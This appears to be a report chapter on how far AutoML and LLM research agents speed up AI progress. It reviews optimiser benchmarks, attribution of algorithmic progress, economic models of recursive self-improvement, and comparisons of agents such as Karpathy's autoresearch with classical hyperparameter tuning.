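AlgoPerf, a competition for training methods run by MLCommons on fixed hardware, let entrants change the training algorithm but not the model. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 18 entries. In the division that allowed five tuning trials, the winner was Distributed Shampoo, which was about 28% faster on average than a NAdamW baseline. It was the fastest on only two of the eight main jobs and won largely because it was reliable. In the division for methods that need no tuning by the user, which had been VeLO's goal, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. This variant of AdamW was designed by people, as was Distributed Shampoo.

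In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals, including Lion, on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They adjusted each optimiser's hyperparameters one at a time until no change helped. They defined speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount its rival needed.

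Much of the progress claimed for new optimisers came from weak baselines. Many papers had used AdamW with settings taken from GPT-3. On a model of 100 million weights, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup many papers had claimed for their new optimisers. Using the same settings for every optimiser doesn't make the comparison fair, because Lion works best with a weight decay (λ) of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

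| Optimiser | Origin | Speed-up its developers reported | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | trained network | over 4× on half of 83 small tasks | training score below untuned Adam's on four larger jobs (Rezk and colleagues) |
| Lion | program search | up to 2× on language models | about the same as AdamW, at most 5% slower (Wen and colleagues) |
| Sophia | people | 2× | no significant speed-up below 500 million weights (Wen and colleagues) |
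| Muon | people | 2× | 1.3× to 1.4× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion weights (Wen and colleagues) |

The fastest optimisers, such as Muon, treat a layer's weights as a table and adjust the whole table together, while AdamW and Lion handle each weight separately. The advantage of the fastest optimisers shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion weights, with eight times the usual amount of text, Muon's average score on ten language tests was 66.98%, against 67.15% for AdamW. Lion fell further behind AdamW as size increased. Wen and colleagues predict by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with the usual amount of text.

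*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), by Qiu, Chen and colleagues, disputes that the decline is inevitable. They extended the transfer rules behind µTransfer to Muon and two similar optimisers, and reduced λ as the models got wider. With these rules, all three stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Developers have already trained the trillion-weight model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. The two studies disagree about large models, but both found a speed-up of at most about 1.4 times, well below the twofold speed-ups reported in earlier papers.

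Such gains are hard to measure because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. At that rate, a 10% speed-up changes the loss by only about 0.5%, and a slightly wrong learning rate can easily produce or hide a difference that small. Before crediting a research agent with finding a 10% faster optimiser, its developers therefore need to retune the old optimiser at the same model size.

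## How far AutoML was adopted, and whether it sped up AI progress

Developers have used AutoML mainly for narrow jobs, such as designing image networks for phones and making finished language models cheaper to run. The largest advances in language models came from people, and the published record shows no speed-up after 2017 attributable to AutoML. Economic models of research help explain this by showing that automating part of the work brings a limited gain, which compounds only if better AI also becomes better at research.

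### Searched designs in use

Architecture search had its clearest practical success on phones. A neural network that runs on a phone has to be fast as well as accurate, and designers find it hard to predict how a change will affect speed on a particular chip. In 2018, Google's MnasNet search ran its candidates on real phones and included the measured delay in each score. MobileNetV3, a Google network from 2019, combined this kind of search with changes that engineers made by hand, including faster first and last layers.

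EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le published in 2019, became a common choice for larger image classifiers. An automated search found the smallest EfficientNet, and Tan and Le enlarged it with a rule they devised, which increases depth, width and image size together. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the network whose success in a 2012 competition started the deep-learning boom. By 2019, EfficientNet could do it with 44 times less compute. But hand-designed networks had already achieved much of that reduction, and EfficientNet's main building block came from an earlier network designed by people.

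NVIDIA has since applied search to language models. Its Puzzle method (2024) starts from a finished model and trains substitutes for each block that imitate the original but need less computation. It then picks the combination that best preserves quality within limits on speed and memory. NVIDIA used it to shrink a Llama model from 70 billion weights to 51 billion, which roughly doubled the amount of text the model could produce per second. Jet-Nemotron (2025) also starts from a trained model. It searches for the layers that can use a less computationally demanding form of attention, the operation that relates each piece of text to the others. Its designers also contributed a new attention block. Both methods reduce the computation needed to run a kind of model that people had already invented.

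Many current language models use a variant of one small product of AutoML, an activation function called Swish. Activation functions are the simple formulas a network applies to the outputs of its layers. Dong and colleagues list the 2017 search that favoured Swish, which other researchers had proposed independently.

### The Transformer, designed by hand

A team at Google designed the Transformer by hand in 2017, the year the company announced its AutoML project. The Transformer relies on attention rather than on the recurrent networks then standard for language, which read text one piece at a time. Google's first architecture search for language could assemble only new recurrent cells, so it could not have found the Transformer.

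A wider search space might not have been enough, because the Transformer's advantage is hard to see in small tests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network, at sizes up to 29 million weights. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017, they estimate a 77-fold advantage. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, point out that the older design can even be more efficient at small enough scales. An architecture search that ranks candidates on a small proxy task could therefore discard a design that would be far better at full size.

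### How researchers tuned in practice

Many researchers did not use automatic hyperparameter tuning, the oldest kind of AutoML. *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux, 2020) asked researchers with papers at two leading conferences how they set hyperparameters. *Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon*, an article from the Montreal research institute Mila, reports that most of them tuned by hand, used rudimentary algorithms, or both. Mila was presenting its own tuning program, so it had a reason to stress this finding.

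Manual tuning was again the most common method in a later survey, *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022), though Bayesian optimisation came second, ahead of grid search and random search. The researchers knew of no hard evidence that manual tuning outperforms advanced methods. They added that manual tuning is hard to repeat because records usually show which values a person tried but not why. Both surveys predate today's research agents, so they describe the AutoML era rather than current practice.

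### Attributing past progress

Ho and colleagues estimated the overall pace of progress from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They assumed that better algorithms act like a larger model and more data:

$$L=\frac{c_1}{(N e^{a(Y-Y_0)})^{p}}+\frac{c_2}{(D e^{b(Y-Y_0)})^{q}}$$

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data and Y is the publication date, counted from a reference year Y₀. The other constants are fitted, and a and b are the rates of algorithmic progress. Any improvement that model size and the amount of data do not explain therefore counts as algorithmic progress, including gains from better-quality data. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

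Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by letting the pace of progress differ before and after a cut-off date, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cut-off, but the difference was small except for 2017, when it was large. The start of 2017 came soon after architecture search became popular, but the Transformer also appeared that year. The data from before 2017 are also sparse, and one large difference among five cut-offs may be partly due to chance. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but warn that their test could miss a smaller one.

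They also estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold (95% interval 3 to 46), or nearly two years of progress at the average pace. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a much larger gain. They removed or reversed known improvements one at a time, measured the loss of efficiency in small models and extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares below are based on their logarithms.

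| Source of gain | Reduction in compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row refers to a correction that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Earlier guidance had told developers to put too much of a growing budget into larger models and too little into more data. The correction was tuning in a broad sense, since it changed two settings, but people did it by fitting a formula to training runs. The third row includes activation functions, and therefore Swish's contribution. The changes in that row also helped less in combination than their separate gains would suggest. In one test, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9.

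AutoML may have contributed in ways this accounting leaves out. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, about 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues could explain. The difference might come from better data, errors in the extrapolation or many small improvements, some of which automated tuning could have found. The table's figure for the Transformer would also include any gain from tuning that helped people get it to work. Neither study can show how fast the field would have moved without AutoML.

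Measured progress also depends on the reference model. Suppose developers keep one modern design and train larger versions each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, because the gap widens with scale. But the design would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so progress measured against that model would be zero. With an LSTM as the reference, faster growth in compute spending would therefore look like faster algorithmic progress, even if nobody invented anything.

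Both data sets end in 2023. For later years, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports an acceleration on three of four measures, driven by models trained to reason step by step, while the evaluation organisation METR found no dramatic acceleration in publicly announced optimisations (*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026).

### How much partial automation can help

If automation makes a share f of research work instant, and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law reduces to

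$$\text{maximum speed-up}=\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Automating 15% of the work makes the whole at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as fast. If AutoML had automated that much and progress had sped up by the full amount, the halving time in Ho and colleagues' data would have fallen from 8.4 months to about 7.1, which is well within their margin of error. The historical record therefore rules out a very large effect from AutoML, but not one of this size.

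The gain from automated tuning is probably smaller than the formula allows, because tuning still takes time. The software replaces a person's decisions about what to try next, but every trial still has to run.

On the other hand, researchers can adapt to automation by doing more of whatever has become cheap. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes this possibility through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. At σ = 0 the tasks have to stay in fixed proportions. Below 1, the limit becomes

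$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share automated | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.18 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |

Tadepalli takes the σ value of 0.61 from an existing economic model of AI automation, and nobody has measured σ well for AI research. The limits also assume unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. Even so, the table shows that a forecast for 90% automation depends heavily on σ, while at 15% the limit stays low in both columns.

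### When improvement compounds

A tool that makes research 1.18 times as fast normally does so once. Progress keeps accelerating only if the gains from better AI outpace the growing difficulty of research, and economists often describe that balance with a growth equation from 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so if R stays fixed, A grows by a smaller percentage each year.

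Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what changes if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of AI then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate becomes proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

and rises over time if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7%. With β = 0.75, each doubling lowers it by about 10%, and the acceleration never starts.

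Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that, at those values, full automation with no other bottleneck would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess.

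AutoML did not close this loop. A better image classifier does not improve the search for the next one, so R did not rise with A. The optimisers that trained one another were an exception, but only within tasks and designs that people had fixed in advance.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for research that AI has only partly automated. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

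1. the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find;
2. the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more capable AI;
3. the percentage gain in AI capability from 1% more efficient algorithms.

For classical AutoML the second number was close to zero, so the product was too, however good the search was. For language models the second number is positive. Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at 1 and the third at 6.5, using a scale on which capability grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. For the product to exceed 1, the second number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more index point raises research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate 9% for recent models, based on productivity gains reported by Anthropic staff, which are probably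 too high. On these figures AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they expect the effect of each extra point to keep growing.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of improvement, and both have to be fast enough. AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, and it has to do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already performs. Architecture search improved greatly only in the second way. It came to need far less compute, but it still only chose network structures.

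Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, and they do in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs within the published ranges. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by up to tenfold between sources, and this input alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

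An acceleration can also start and then stall. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, the total falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Progress is also limited by how long each round of improvement takes. Ord shows that progress cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless that time shrinks towards zero, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more.

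### Whether experiment compute is a binding limit

The growth condition above treats research as mental work, but most ideas in machine learning need testing. If AI supplied a million extra researchers and no extra chips, they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Whether this would stop an acceleration depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. If research depends on total compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, so each can easily replace the other. But the largest models also grew, so a test near full size needed more compute each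 year. If research depends on how many of these tests a company can run, the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

If the elasticity is above 1, the earlier condition still applies and AI labour can drive an acceleration. If it is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping, and progress could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

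Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. That assumption holds constant the number of full-size experiments a company could run, but the second estimate depends on variation in that number. The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, although the two ratios may define research compute differently.

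The history of the Transformer supports the view that compute is a binding limit. If the best ideas show their value only at large scale, researchers need large experiments to recognise them and large training runs to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing.

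The counterargument is that researchers already learn a good deal from small experiments, for example through the µTransfer rules. AI researchers might find better rules of this kind, or choose their experiments more carefully. They could also keep improving a finished model with further training instead of starting again. But scores that take little compute can mislead, as those from weight sharing in architecture search sometimes ranked designs no better than chance.

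In a July 2026 note on their joint paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say the evidence that compute or any other single factor is a bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper proposes a direct test in which AI companies would randomly vary the labour and compute they give research teams. A cheaper version is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

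## Research agents and classical methods on the same tuning task

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published a small program in which one language model improves another by rewriting its training script. Other researchers soon ran older tuning methods on the same script. The best code-editing agent and TPE, a method from 2011, performed about equally well when each had 24 hours of training time. Agents have done better in tests that allow only a few trials or reward early progress, where knowing what usually works matters more.

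### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy (2026) describes the program in *autoresearch* as a "small but real" training setup. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures results, and the agent may not change it. The second contains instructions written by a person. The third is the training script, and the agent may change anything in it, including the network's structure and the optimiser.

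1. The agent edits the script.
2. The script trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. The program measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better.
4. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved, discards it if not, and starts again.

Each experiment trains for a fixed five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The fixed time makes large and small models comparable on one machine, but not between machines, because a faster GPU does more training in the same time.

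Karpathy left an agent running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, and a larger model trained 11% faster with all 20, according to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026). The newsletter Latent Space lists the kinds of change, such as adjustments to regularisation, attention, initial weights and AdamW's constants. It also relays a report that Claude Opus 4.6 kept the loop going for more than 12 hours, while GPT-5.4 did not follow the instruction to loop forever.

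The 11% figure has no random-search baseline. The keep-or-discard rule can also make a useless edit permanent after one lucky five-minute run. Regularised evolution dealt with the same problem by deleting the oldest members of its population. The test on a larger model partly guards against this, since it shows that the 20 changes helped as a group, though not that each one did.

### The dispute over novelty

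Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. He replied that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent is a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can access the internet.

Bayesian optimisation learns from earlier experiments, as did Google's 2016 controller, and AutoML-Zero wrote whole learning algorithms in code. But AutoML-Zero started from nothing, while Karpathy's agent starts from a good script and its model was trained on much of the field's literature. The agent can therefore make a sensible edit on its first attempt, in a space far too large for random search.

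Karpathy expects every leading AI company to use the method at scale, with agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones. Developers already tune language models in roughly this way, with people choosing what to promote. As Kahn points out, the agent in autoresearch tunes a model much smaller than itself, so its discoveries do not make it a better researcher.

### Nine methods on one training script

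*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agent also searches better than older software by comparing nine methods on Karpathy's script. One of the researchers, Frank Hutter, had helped develop SMAC, one of the methods tested, and had co-written the 2019 checklist for architecture search.

A program extracted 14 settings from the script, and the researchers chose a range for each. The settings included the number of layers, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the pattern of short and long attention windows. Eight of the nine methods could change only these settings, while Karpathy's original agent could edit the whole script. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials, and three runs with different seeds. The time the language models took to respond did not count toward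 the 24 hours.

The last column gives the share of trials that crashed because the model was too large for the GPU's memory. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation between runs. Karpathy's default settings score about 0.991.

| Method | What it may change | Best score | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Qwen 27B) | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
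| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent, Opus 4.6 | whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent, Qwen 27B | whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | whole script | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as in its original paper | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
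| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 14 settings | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent, Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Qwen 27B is an open-weight model with 27 billion weights. Both versions of LLAMBO also used it. LLAMBO is an earlier method that uses a language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation.

TPE improved on the default score by 0.0142, almost four times as much as random search did. Over three runs each, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

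$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{3}}$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. TPE's lead over random search is 0.0105, more than six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 is 0.0002, about a tenth of a standard error. Ferreira and colleagues wrote that code editing with leading models narrows the gap to classical methods "but does not close it", but this result can't distinguish a small gap from none.

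The best Centaur leads TPE by 0.0029, or 2.2 standard errors, but with so few runs the usual 5% test requires about 3. CMA-ES alone ranged from 0.9741 in its best run to 0.9829 in its worst, a wider range than the gap between the first and seventh rows of the table.

### Why the small agents did badly with fixed settings

With the same Qwen model, the agent scored 0.9814 when it could edit the script and 0.9904 when it could change only the 14 settings (lower is better). It hardly explored in the restricted version. With every setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average distance between consecutive trials was 0.06 for the agent, 0.41 for TPE and 1.38 for random search. Because the agent stayed close to the default settings, it almost never ran out of memory, but its score also stayed close to the default score.

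LLAMBO had the opposite problem. It tried very different settings but crashed about as often as random search, while TPE and CMA-ES learned which regions to avoid. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that small and medium-sized language models lose track of the results of earlier trials. The original version of LLAMBO supports this, since it received the results of failed trials and still crashed 48% of the time. The Optuna version is poor evidence because its code did not pass failed trials to the model.

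Editing code makes better use of what a language model has learned from the code it was trained on, but it demands more skill. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters achieved almost nothing by editing code (0.9910), and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scripts failed in 87% to 94% of trials.

The code-editing agent and TPE had different search spaces, a weakness this comparison shares with many architecture-search papers. The agent's score reflects both how well it searched and the value of changes that TPE was not allowed to make. The near-tie could mean that the agent searched as well as TPE, or that it searched less well in a better space.

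### How Centaur combines the two

Ferreira and colleagues designed Centaur to share CMA-ES's running estimate of where good settings lie with a language model.

1. On 70% of trials, CMA-ES chooses the settings as usual.
2. On the other 30%, the language model receives the centre, width and shape of the distribution CMA-ES is drawing from, along with its proposal, the five best trials so far and the latest 20.
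3. The model may accept the proposal or replace it. Qwen 27B replaced it every time.
4. CMA-ES updates its estimate from the result, whichever of the two chose the settings.

In one successful trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 examples and long attention windows throughout. The language model replaced these with a batch of 64, a size that suits GPU hardware, and short windows, which need less memory. CMA-ES would have had to learn such facts by trial and error.

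It is less clear how much of Centaur's success comes from this kind of knowledge. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model chose 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its choices were no more productive than those of CMA-ES. The smallest Qwen model also worked as well in Centaur as the one with 27 billion weights. Occasional large jumps might help CMA-ES whatever their source, but none of the nine methods replaced the language model's jumps with random ones.

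When the language model, Qwen 27B, chose 80% of the trials, Centaur's score worsened to 0.9902, far behind CMA-ES alone. Shares of 10% to 50% all gave scores between 0.974 and 0.977, too close to tell which share is best from two or three runs each.

### Reruns with more seeds and newer models

In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues added more runs and two newer Claude models, and cautioned readers about their original three-run results. With eight runs, TPE's average improved from 0.9768 to 0.9755. CMA-ES averaged 0.9774.

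| Language model | Agent, 14 settings | Agent, whole script | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B (March) | 0.9904 | 0.9814 | 0.9763 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.9757 | 0.9753 | 0.9738 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.9752 | 0.9790 | 0.9764 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9764 | 0.9800 | 0.9780 |

In the new runs with Claude models, the agent restricted to 14 settings did about as well as TPE, so its failure in March was due largely to the weaker model. Freedom to edit the script helped in March, but Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored worse with it. Five runs each are too few to be sure of this.

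Centaur with Opus 4.6 still had the best average, and a test against TPE gave a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. But this was one of nine comparisons, and if all nine methods were no better than TPE and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 40% of the time. Centaur did not beat TPE with either of the newer models.

These Claude models are now several releases old, and the May runs included no OpenAI model, so these results don't show how current agents would do on Karpathy's script.

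### Architectures or numbers in 10,000 experiments

The 14 settings mostly adjust one type of network, so Ferreira and colleagues' test shows little about whether agents can choose between fundamentally different designs. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) addresses that question with 10,469 experiments, carried out over 27 days by two agents running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Each design combined a pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers (the backbone) with a smaller network that tracks changes over time (the encoder). Li lists six backbones, five encoders, and options for the loss function and training, which give 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning rate.

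Li grouped the experiments by backbone and encoder and calculated

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation in score between groups}}{\text{total variation in score}}$$

Architecture accounted for 94% of the variation and the remaining choices for 6%. Li concludes that the agents were doing real architecture search. The 94% figure depends heavily on how many experiments each group contains, and fell to 50% when Li sampled ten from each. Most of the effect came from the backbone. Among designs that used the winning backbone, V-JEPA 2, the encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation.

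More importantly, η² measures how much architecture affects the score, not what the agents did. Suppose half the experiments use a backbone that averages 0.60 and half use one that averages 0.90, while tuning moves each score up or down by 0.02. The variance between groups is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the variance within them is 0.02² = 0.0004, so η² is 98%, even if an agent spent nearly all its time on tuning. In Li's own check on a second set of collision videos, architecture explained 75% of the variance across 31 experiments, even though their designs were chosen at random with no agent involved.

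The evidence that the agents changed architectures is better. They began with backbones made for still images, moved to V-JEPA 2 during the campaign, and later combined three backbones in a way the original design space did not include. That combination ranked tenth. Agents also directly proposed four of the five best designs, and an automatic sweep of settings produced the other. But the agents mostly chose among existing components, as architecture search does.

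Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the agents' experiments were counted only after the last of four bugs was fixed. By then the agents had seen results from about 7,500 earlier experiments, while random search started with none. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 that Li reports for the best design overall.

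The bugs show how much the campaign depended on people. One made the program ignore the chosen loss function, and another made it evaluate models on contaminated test data. Three of the bugs silently affected about 8,975 experiments before people fixed them. Over three days of repairs, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245.

The two papers measure different things, so their findings are compatible. Ferreira and colleagues gave several methods the same budget and compared their best scores, starting from a network that people had already designed well. Li analysed a single campaign in which the best scores for different backbones ranged from 0.556 to 0.9245. Choosing an architecture matters more when the options are that far apart, as the replication studies of architecture search also found. Li's paper cannot show whether TPE would have found V-JEPA 2 sooner, because its TPE baseline only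 chose among experiments the agents had already created.

### Agents that use Bayesian optimisation as a tool

In Centaur, a fixed rule determines when the language model takes a turn. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an agent, Sara, that chooses every trial and can consult a Bayesian optimisation program called lenz at any point. Sara can request a proposal, check what the surrogate predicts for its own ideas, or narrow the search to a promising region. It can also change the goal partway through without discarding earlier results.

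The table shows the median gap over ten runs between each method's final result and the best known result on three hyperparameter-tuning tasks. Ax is a standard Bayesian optimisation program, and the quasi-random method spreads its trials evenly. The language-model methods used Opus 4.8 except in the last column.

| Task | Quasi-random | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara | Sara with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
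| Airlines | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Covertype | 10.40 | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Dionis | 12.52 | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 | 2.42 |

Centaur, which did best on Karpathy's script, did about as badly here as the quasi-random method. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that its initial CMA-ES trials and fixed schedule kept the language model from helping early on. LLAMBO, which did poorly on Karpathy's script with a smaller model, was competitive on two of the three tasks. Rankings from one tuning problem need not hold on another.

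Sara's early advantage came mostly from the written description of the problem. Without it, Sara converged at about the same rate as Ax. On simulated chemical reactions, LLAMBO used the description to start well but then levelled off far from the best yield, while Sara kept improving with the help of the surrogate.

Brunzema and colleagues also tested the agent without lenz's predictions and proposals. On standard mathematical test functions, the agent sometimes recognised the function from its results and used what it remembered, even though the researchers had renamed the inputs and moved the best point. An apparent gain in search skill can therefore be partly memory, a problem that random search and TPE do not have. To address this, the researchers added randomly generated functions that no model could have seen. With 12 or 16 inputs, the agent did clearly better with lenz than without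 it. However, Sara works only on defined lists of settings, so the experiments do not cover code editing.

### Tests with few trials

Agents did better on two later benchmarks. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave each method only five attempts to improve the settings on each of 30 machine-learning tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting settings and 1 matches a published reference result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31, compared with −0.03 for random search and −0.11 for TPE.

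With only five trials, TPE still samples settings almost at random. The scoring also disadvantaged the classical methods because it counted the fifth attempt rather than the best of the five. Random search was therefore scored on a single random draw, whereas an agent can use its last attempt to return to settings that worked.

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest comparison and includes tuning tasks from Bayesmark, the test suite used in the 2020 tuning competition. On those tasks, an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.554, against 0.432 for the best classical method, 0.344 for TPE and 0.273 for random search. The agent also won in three of the other four areas, but lost to a classical method at tuning databases (0.525 against 0.660).

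These scores are 70% the quality of the best result so far, averaged over the run, and 30% the quality of the final result. A method that averages 0.85 and finishes at 0.90 scores 0.865, while one that averages 0.60 and finishes at a perfect 1.00 scores 0.72. The agent's lead therefore shows that it finds good settings quickly, which is valuable when each trial takes a lot of time or compute, but it may not end with better ones.

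Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding numerical tools. Across eight tasks, the agent averaged 0.589 on its own and 0.574 when it could get suggestions from a Bayesian optimiser. This differs from Sara's results on random functions, where the agent had no description and the surrogate mattered most. Describing the task and its settings generally helped, while more specific advice was less reliable.

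If a self-improvement threshold required agents to beat classical tuning, whether they met it would therefore depend on the number of trials. The same kind of agent could pass after five trials and tie after 300. For the test to be meaningful, an assessor would need to fix the budget in advance, count the compute used by the language model as well as by the trials, and include tasks the model could not have memorised. Even then, the test would cover only the choice of settings, whereas newer benchmarks such as *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) test whether agents can design algorithms.

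## Research agents that search over algorithms and their own code

Some research agents can now change any part of a program, including code that trains language models and code that controls the agents themselves. They have cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% and improved a research agent by rewriting it. Researchers also tested whether the improved agent was better at making further improvements, but the result was inconclusive.

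### How AlphaEvolve works

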